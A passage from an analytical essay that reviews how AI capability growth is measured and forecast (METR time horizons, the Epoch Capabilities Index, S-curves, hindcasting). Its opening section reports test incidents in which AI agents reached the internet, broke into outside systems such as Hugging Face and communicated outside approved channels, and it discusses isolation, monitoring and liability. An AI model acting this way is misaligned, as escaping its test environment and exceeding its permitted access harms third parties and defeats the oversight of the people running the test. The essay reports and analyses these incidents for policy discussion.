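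Meta also blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model unintended internet access. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* reports that the testing firm said the model had not escaped from an isolated environment or used a sophisticated attack. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

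In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Whether any law required isolation

None of the laws examined here required the companies to isolate their models during tests. The EU's AI Act exempts most testing before release, and California's SB 53 does not require a company to promise isolation in its safety framework.

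Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that California's law sets a high bar for reporting, so the companies may not even have had to report the incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act also covers a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Once that act is in force, OpenAI might have to report a similar incident to New York, but only after it had happened.

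On September 18 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend, by November 16, changes to the law covering a "kill switch", outside safety evaluators at AI companies, and the reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. The list did not include isolation during tests. A kill switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on May 26, but the company did not connect their activity to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, 55 days later. One of its teams had noticed some of the unauthorized activity in May, but the people who handled the security response in early July did not understand what it meant. In Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would leave detailed safety rules to a new agency, which could require isolation.

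A law that required companies to verify isolation before each test would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. It might not have been enough at OpenAI, because the company had tested its isolation and the agents still found flaws that nobody knew about. The law would also have had to require monitoring during the test. To prevent the British incident, the law would have had to forbid that kind of test, and researchers would then have learned less about how the model behaves on the real internet.

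### The case against limiting connection

Connection also makes many AI systems useful. An assistant that cannot reach the web cannot look up today's news, and the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes could not have shared their progress without being connected. OpenAI, which sells systems in which several agents work together, says that communication between agents "is not problematic behavior on its own". It attributes the trouble in July to agents with different tasks communicating outside the channels it had approved.

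People also need connections to watch what AI systems do. OpenAI found afterward that its current monitoring software, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A badly drafted limit on connections could block such monitoring along with the dangerous connections.

Liability might give companies a reason to be careful without forbidding any useful link. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said an ordinary security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and perhaps regulators. But a victim has to know about a break-in before it can sue. The earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, and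 the two organizations it had reached by the time of the disclosure had not noticed anything. Liability would therefore work much better alongside a duty to keep records and tell the victims.

It would work worst where the damage is too large for any company to pay for. No court award could compensate a country for a nuclear launch, and a long power grid failure could cost more than most developers are worth. The case for an outright limit is much stronger for links to nuclear weapons or the power grid than for links to a web browser.

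## Choosing a measure of machine progress

Del Monte's argument also requires machine intelligence to be growing exponentially (premise 3). Del Monte never specified a measure of intelligence, so anyone checking the premise has to choose one. The choice can determine whether the premise holds, because the same series of machines can improve by a constant amount each year on one measure and by a constant percentage on another.

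Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, argues that no such scale exists for AI. A higher score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, usually shows that one model is better than another but, as Lewis points out, not how much better. The objection is sound for intelligence as a whole, but a narrower measure can still be informative if its units mean something outside the test and readers know what it leaves out.

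### Computing power, test scores and money

Training compute has clear units and can keep doubling, but it can be misleading because it measures inputs. A developer who learns to build an equally good model with a tenth of the compute has made progress, but a chart of training compute would show a decline.

Test scores measure a model's output, but they have a ceiling. A model that gets 60% of the questions right cannot double its score, and one that goes from 98% to 99% halves its errors while gaining a single point. Scores therefore level off near the top even if models keep improving. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that models are reaching the ceilings of individual benchmarks faster and faster. They also note that test writers often pick questions on which current models do badly compared with people, which biases the comparison.

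OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. It can only fall so far, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and it is only distantly related to anything a user would recognize as ability.

The same models can look much weaker when measured in money. In July 2026 the evaluation group METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 in human work. Six AI models then tried to beat the record, with up to $10,000 to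 spend per run. The best two improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Above a model's horizon, a human was the better investment. Stronger models have come out since, but even those in the trial would have looked impressive on METR's better-known measure, the time horizon.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. It is measured in minutes and hours, which have meaning outside the test.

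METR starts with tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues give examples from the original set. The shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

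METR then times skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as a one-hour task. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR records every run as a success or a failure.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. To describe the decline, METR fits a curve by logistic regression, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write in this form:

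log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time in minutes, and "log" is the natural logarithm. The fraction on the left is the odds, so a model that succeeds four times for every failure has odds of 4. The number *a* reflects the model's ability, and *b* is how much the left side falls each time the task doubles in length.

At a 50% success rate, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. The equation then gives log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b*, so the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes.

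Suppose the fit for an invented model gives *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6. Then *a*/*b* is 7, and the 50% horizon is 2^7 = 128 minutes, a little over two hours. The same curve predicts 98.5% success on one-minute tasks and 24% on eight-hour tasks. At 80% success, the odds are 4, whose natural logarithm is 1.386, so log₂(*t*) = (4.2 − 1.386)/0.6 = 4.69 and the horizon is about 26 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the model's horizon from about two hours to about half an hour.

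Suppose its successor has *a* = 4.8 and the same *b*. Its 50% horizon is 2^8 = 256 minutes, twice as long. Each further increase of 0.6 in *a* doubles the horizon again. If *a* rose by 0.6 each year, a chart would show *a* as a straight line and the time horizon as an exponential curve, although both came from the same test results.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

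METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or agents could split them. The time horizon therefore compares one agent with one person. Del Monte's threshold is the combined intelligence of all humans, so even an AI system with a career-long time horizon might be well above or well below it.

### The record up to Claude Mythos Preview

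The first results, from March 2025, are now out of date. In the revised paper, Kwa and colleagues estimate a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The horizon therefore doubled nearly 12 times in just over six years. Across the leading models, they found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

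In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Most of the models were the same, and the change came mainly from the tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Even with the time horizon as the measure, the measured rate of progress therefore depends on which tasks are used.

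The larger set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, and soon there were few tasks left that the best models failed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) also attributes the wide interval to the shortage of hard tasks, and does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

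The last model on the chart is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. Its estimated horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take almost a year.

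When METR added the result on May 8, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The chart ended there because METR had too few long tasks to keep up with improving AI models. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, uses METR's data and excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours from its trend.

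In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that Mythos would have fallen short on plenty of tasks if METR had required 80% or 95%. Mythos's 80% horizon was indeed only about four hours. But 80% horizons have risen at nearly the same rate as 50% horizons, so requiring more reliability mostly delays when models reach a given task length. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the delay is 2.3 doublings, or about ten months at the recent rate. Nobody has good data for 99%, which would take many more tasks to measure, most of them very short.

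Marcus also points out that the chart covers only software work. In follow-up research, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, so even one model has no single time horizon. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Equal multiples and equal progress

METR's formula assumes that doubling the time a task takes a human always makes the task harder for AI by the same amount, whether the time goes from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 26 AI systems and all 228 tasks.

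They first replaced log₂(*t*) with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. They also built a model based on item-response theory, a method from educational testing. It uses the record of which systems solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each system's ability together. On all 12 measures, both approaches predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard formula did.

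The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its length, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. A small improvement in ability is therefore enough to raise a system's time horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

Equal multiples of the time horizon therefore need not mean equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, and each would count as almost two years of progress at METR's original rate, but Nguyen and Fithian find the first much easier. The correction matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, whose time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes exaggerate the differences between them.

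The two statisticians say they do not challenge the overall exponential rise. The method does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it does not build in the pattern over time. When they plotted their estimates of ability directly, after adjusting the scale, the result almost matched METR's chart.

Their finding is a bigger problem for predicting future progress than for measuring past progress. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty increases with length beyond that. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, models could go from completing one to completing the other very quickly. If difficulty rises steeply with length, the time horizon could stall even while the models' underlying ability improves as fast as before.

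### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capabilities index avoids running out of tasks by combining many benchmarks, so that harder ones can measure progress once models score near the maximum on easier ones. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains its method, which jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks, much as a chess rating compares players who have never met.

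The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, describes how Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. That makes GPT-5 look about 15% better. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50, the gap would still be 20 points, but GPT-5 would look 67% better. Because percentages on the index are meaningless, the index alone cannot show whether progress is exponential.

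The estimated capabilities rise in a nearly straight line, by about the same number of points each year, even though the method uses no information about release dates or compute. *Messier* (2026), by another team, ranked 74 models from a separate collection of agent test results and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This supports the ECI's order of the models but does not check the distances between them.

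To connect the points to something meaningful, one can compare them with time horizons. Among models that METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, according to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. If *E* is a model's score, and *H*₀ is the horizon of a model with score *E*₀, then roughly

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^((*E* − *E*₀)/5).

ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two recent rates for the index. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Fourteen points make 2.8 doublings, so the horizon would double every 4.3 months and grow about sevenfold in a year. At 16.4 points it would double every 3.7 months and grow almost tenfold.

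A steady gain of 14 ECI points a year and a sevenfold increase in time horizon each year can therefore describe the same progress. Marcus cites the ECI to calm readers, noting that Mythos was not far from the index's trend. But if new models stay on that straight line, time horizons still double every few months.

The rule of five points comes from models that METR could measure, and it may fail for stronger ones. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. No task set can yet check this estimate directly. The index has recently been rising faster, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that change.

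### Task lengths at OpenAI and Google

In late 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents succeed at their researchers' real work. The writer Ramez Naam compared these figures with the benchmarks in November. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The time horizons derived from the ECI were about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

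OpenAI's own reports support the main point, that agents do much worse on this work than the benchmark trend suggests. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November, reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. METR's formula can convert these percentages into rough time horizons. The calculation below treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints.

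| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% matches Naam's partly by luck. Naam adjusted OpenAI's number upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. A curve through only two points also becomes unreliable when extended to much shorter tasks, so the last column is the weakest.

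Even so, the table shows that the measured growth rate depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's benchmark. The implied 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. OpenAI's figures could therefore be used to argue for either rapid exponential growth or near-stagnation.

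The 80% horizon is low partly because length is a poor guide to difficulty in this kind of work. An agent can complete a long task of one kind yet fail a short task of another. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

OpenAI's results also depend on how it judges success. In its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changes because researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI warned that this may account for some of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia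 artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). The changing mix could also understate improvement if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents. METR's trend is easier to interpret because its task set stays the same from one model to the next, apart from occasional revisions.

The data Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model suggest that OpenAI's low figure is not unique to OpenAI. But they cover only one period, so they cannot show how fast workplace horizons are growing.

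A large part of the gap may exist because the two measures are based on different people's time. METR says a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and that someone who already knew the project might be much faster. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. At that ratio, a task that takes an OpenAI expert 16 minutes could take a contractor between 80 minutes and almost five hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between about two-fold and seven-fold. This correction applies only if OpenAI's time estimates assume someone who knows the code well. Naam accepts that expert speed could account for a factor of up to ten, but argues that the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

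Another reason is that the benchmark tasks are unusually tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, agents don't have to deal with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have lasting costs. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks in their set but improved on them at a similar rate, and success rates at OpenAI have risen too. But even the messier tasks in a benchmark are much tidier than most research.

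A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems, because it amounts to only five doublings. At METR's recent rate, workplace performance would be less than two years behind the benchmark. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. If so, a trend line drawn from the benchmark would overstate how fast AI is improving at real work, as well as how good it already is.

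## Fitting a curve and extending it into the future

Premise 3 is that machine intelligence has been growing exponentially and will continue to do so. A curve that fits past measurements supports only the claim about the past. Accepting the forecast also requires a reason to expect the growth to continue. In 2014, the usual reason came from the history of computer hardware.

### Moore's law and accelerating returns

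In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. He expected this to continue, but in 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* says Moore's law has held for more than 50 years, which is true of the two-year version. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years would bring that to 77 billion by 2021, and Apple's M1 Max chip of that year had 57 billion.

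Kurzweil made a wider claim in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He argued that the rate of change in evolving systems, including technology, tends to increase exponentially, and called this the law of accelerating returns. He charted how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money could buy, going back to about 1900. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one technology neared its limits, another took over, so the end of Moore's law need not end the larger trend.

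He attributed the pattern to feedback. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the knowledge of how to build computers. If *V* is proportional to *W*, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, then *W* grows at a rate proportional to itself, so its growth is exponential. This assumes that doubling the knowledge always doubles the computing power per dollar. If later discoveries help less than earlier ones, the same feedback produces slower growth.

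Updated versions of Kurzweil's chart cover about 120 years and still climb. The seven latest points on one of them are all Nvidia graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. This is the kind of takeover Kurzweil described, though these processors help only with work that programmers can split up in this way.

Kurzweil's dates have held up less well than his curve. He predicted that by 2019, $4,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Adjusted for inflation, that sum would have bought five Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. Together they could perform about 7 × 10^13 operations per second at ordinary precision, roughly 300 times too few. With a doubling every two years, closing that gap would take about 16 years. Using the less precise arithmetic of AI programs would narrow the gap but not close it.

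Computers may have improved faster than exponentially over very long periods. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite studies that found this, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. They also show that not all technologies improve exponentially. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Nuclear power became two or three times as expensive over roughly the same period, and the inflation-adjusted price of coal is about what it was in 1890.

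### Why early data fit two curves

The main rival to an exponential curve is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The two formulas are

exponential: *E*(*t*) = *A*₀ × e^(*rt*)

logistic: *L*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *r* is the growth rate, *K* is the ceiling and *t*₀ is the turning point, when the logistic curve is at half its ceiling and adding the most per year. Long before the turning point, the 1 in the denominator is tiny next to the other term, and the logistic formula reduces to *K* × e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)), an ordinary exponential. If extended, that exponential overshoots the logistic curve by a factor of 1 / (1 − *L*/*K*), which depends only on how close the curve is to its ceiling.

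| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the exponential overshoots |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

Measurements of AI are far too rough to reveal an 11% gap. METR puts GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 214 minutes, with a 95% interval of 117 to 480. That interval extends about a factor of two in each direction, so for a single model even the gap at the turning point could be mistaken for measurement error. Results from several successive models would reveal the slowdown sooner. But if the horizon doubles every four months, it rises from 10% to 50% of its ceiling in about 13 months, which leaves little time to notice.

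METR explains on its results page why it does not use a logistic curve for its forecasts. It has seen no sign of slowing, and when all the data come from the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Modis's S-curves and Kurzweil's reply

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, argued against Kurzweil in a 2006 article, *The Singularity Myth*. Modis argued that growth uses up something limited, such as food, customers or room for improvement. Rabbits on an island multiply exponentially while grass is plentiful and stop when it runs short. He concluded that an exponential trend in technology is the early part of an S-curve that has not yet begun to flatten. Kurzweil had used Modis's list of milestones in the history of the universe as evidence of acceleration. When Modis fitted a logistic curve to that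 list, the rate of change peaked near the end of the twentieth century.

Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology starts before the old one is exhausted, and that the successive curves add up to an exponential.

This is arithmetically possible if new technologies keep arriving on time and each brings a large enough gain. Suppose that a new technology arrives every ten years and makes computing 100 times as cheap before it levels off. A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings, so over the long run the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. If each technology takes 15 years to arrive instead, the doubling time stretches to 27 months. If each arrives on time but brings only a tenfold gain, the doubling time becomes three years. New technologies have replaced old ones in the past, but that does not show that another will follow. Modis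 has no general proof that they will stop coming either, so the dispute depends on what engineers can still invent.

### A logistic curve fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) applied the S-curve objection to METR's time horizons. They used the 15 models that METR had counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and computed the ceiling, growth rate and turning point that best fit the models' horizons. The best fit put the turning point at June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

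They also fitted a more elaborate formula, which multiplies an AI model's "base" ability by a boost from reasoning. Developers had begun training models to reason step by step before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Ge and colleagues tried three shapes for the two components. They compared the curves by the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and measured horizons, which gives the size of a typical miss in minutes.

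| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

By this score, the logistic curve is about 12 times as good as METR's exponential. Much of the advantage comes from fitting the logistic curve to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where errors count as percentages.

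Suppose a curve overestimates GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 20% and underestimates GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by half. The errors are 34.6 and 2.7 minutes, so once they are squared, the newer model's error counts about 160 times as much as GPT-4's. In logarithms, GPT-4's error counts about 14 times as much as the newer model's, because a factor of two is a larger error than 20%. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models, which happened to lie close to a straight line, and very little on the years when horizons were short. A fit in logarithms gives each doubling equal weight, so it is the fairer test of whether growth has been exponential.

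Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the curves were built to minimize different errors. They also tested each curve on the same data they used to fit it, which favors curves with more adjustable numbers. They say they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast.

### The ceiling the fit implies

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point, so the date of the turning point is enough to estimate where this curve levels off. METR's original task set gave horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes at its turning point in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes, or three hours and 20 minutes.

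One model's estimated horizon had already exceeded that ceiling of 200 minutes before the paper appeared. In December 2025 METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, though the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the true horizon could still have been below 200. The result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, is much harder to reconcile with the ceiling. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, nearly five times the ceiling, and even the low end of the interval, 8.5 hours, is two and a half times as high. METR had changed its task set between the two estimates, but the change raised no re-estimated model's horizon by more than 55%, and raising the ceiling by 55% brings it to only a little over five hours.

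The measurement refutes this curve and the claim that growth in time horizons had passed its turning point by June 2025, but not the broader suggestion that a ceiling exists. If the true ceiling were 2,000 hours, a model with a 16-hour time horizon would have reached 0.8% of it, and the exponential and logistic curves would still differ by less than 1%.

In the model with separate base and reasoning components, the estimated turning point is November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, is evidence against that flattening. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI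 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The same update gives a reason not to extend the curve to every kind of work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Progress on work that needs judgment could already be flattening into an S-curve while the curve for checkable tasks keeps rising.

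### What happens when S-curves multiply

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about progress that depends on several technologies at once. They assume that overall capability is the product of *k* logistic curves with evenly spaced turning points:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) × σ(*x* − 2α) × … × σ(*x* − *k*α), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *x* is time and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between turning points. Before time zero, all *k* components grow exponentially. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the product grows roughly as e^(*kx*), or *k* times as fast as any one component. Each time a component passes its turning point, the product's growth rate falls by about one. After the last turning point, at *x* = *k*α, the product stays above a quarter of its maximum.

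If five components each double every 20 months, their product at first doubles every 4 months. As the components level off one by one, the product's doubling time lengthens to 5 months, then to about 7, 10 and 20, and then growth stops. The early data alone would look like a clean exponential.

METR's record shows growth speeding up instead. The doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A fixed set of technologies that all grow from the start, as in the theorem, would not speed up. A new technology has to join, as reasoning did, and Kurzweil relies on this succession. The theorem still makes his condition exact, because a product with no new components must level off. Ge and colleagues leave open whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming, and curve fitting cannot settle that.

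### How well trends have predicted other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested extrapolation outside AI in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They tested six proposed laws on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. For each year in a record, they fitted a law only to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and compared the forecast with the actual costs, a method called hindcasting.

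Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, forecast best. Moore's law, in the general form that costs fall exponentially with time, did almost as well. One of the six laws fitted past data well but made such large and inconsistent forecasting errors that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The logistic curve's low error on METR's data also measures only how well the curve fits the past, so it doesn't show that the curve will forecast well.

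Forecasts were less accurate the further they extended into the future. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as a logarithm, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts the same in either direction, and found that the square root of this error rose by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11, so the expected error grew from about twofold to about fivefold over those ten years.

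Farmer and Lafond explain why errors build up. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which each year moves by a constant amount plus a random shock. If shocks were only noise around a fixed line, a bad year would leave later years unaffected. In a random walk every shock becomes part of the starting point for the next year. The forecaster must also estimate the drift from a limited record, and any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast. If the shocks are independent with variance *K*² (*K* is no longer a ceiling here), and the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

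*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*).

METR's record is about seven years long. With *m* = 7, the typical error four years ahead is 2.3 times the error one year ahead. For a forecast from 2026 to 2045, the typical error is nearly eight times the one-year error, and most of it comes from uncertainty about the drift. These are errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so the forecast time horizon can be off by a much larger factor.

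Farmer and Lafond applied the method to 53 technologies and found that long-term trends were consistent enough to be useful, even though some broke. For solar modules, they estimated only about a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be at or above the 2013 price. Expert judgment doesn't necessarily do better. For decades, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. So an exponential trend deserves some weight as a forecast, with a margin of error that widens every year. But both studies examined the cost of making a product, and an AI system's time horizon might behave differently.

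Moore's and Wright's laws gave close results across the 62 cases, in most of which production grew exponentially. Under that condition, the two laws give the same predictions. If production grew more slowly, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but would fall more slowly under Wright's. AI developers have likewise raised their spending on computing almost every year, so we can't tell from past data whether capability improves with time or with spending. If it depends on spending, the trend could slow when companies can no longer afford to keep multiplying their budgets.

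Agreement between two forecasting methods may be little reassurance that the forecast is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when Moore's law gave a large error, Wright's law usually gave one of similar size in the same direction.

### From 16 hours to a work-year

A full-time work-year is about 2,000 hours. Going from a time horizon of 16 hours to one of 2,000 hours would be a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings (log₂ 125 ≈ 7). That would take about 28 months if the time horizon doubles every four months, and about 49 months if it doubles every seven.

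The table counts from METR's March 2026 test of Mythos Preview. That result is uncertain too, so the table includes both ends of its 95% interval.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 7.9 | 32 months (late 2028) | 55 months (late 2030) |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 28 months (mid-2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |
| 55 hours | 5.2 | 21 months (late 2027) | 36 months (spring 2029) |

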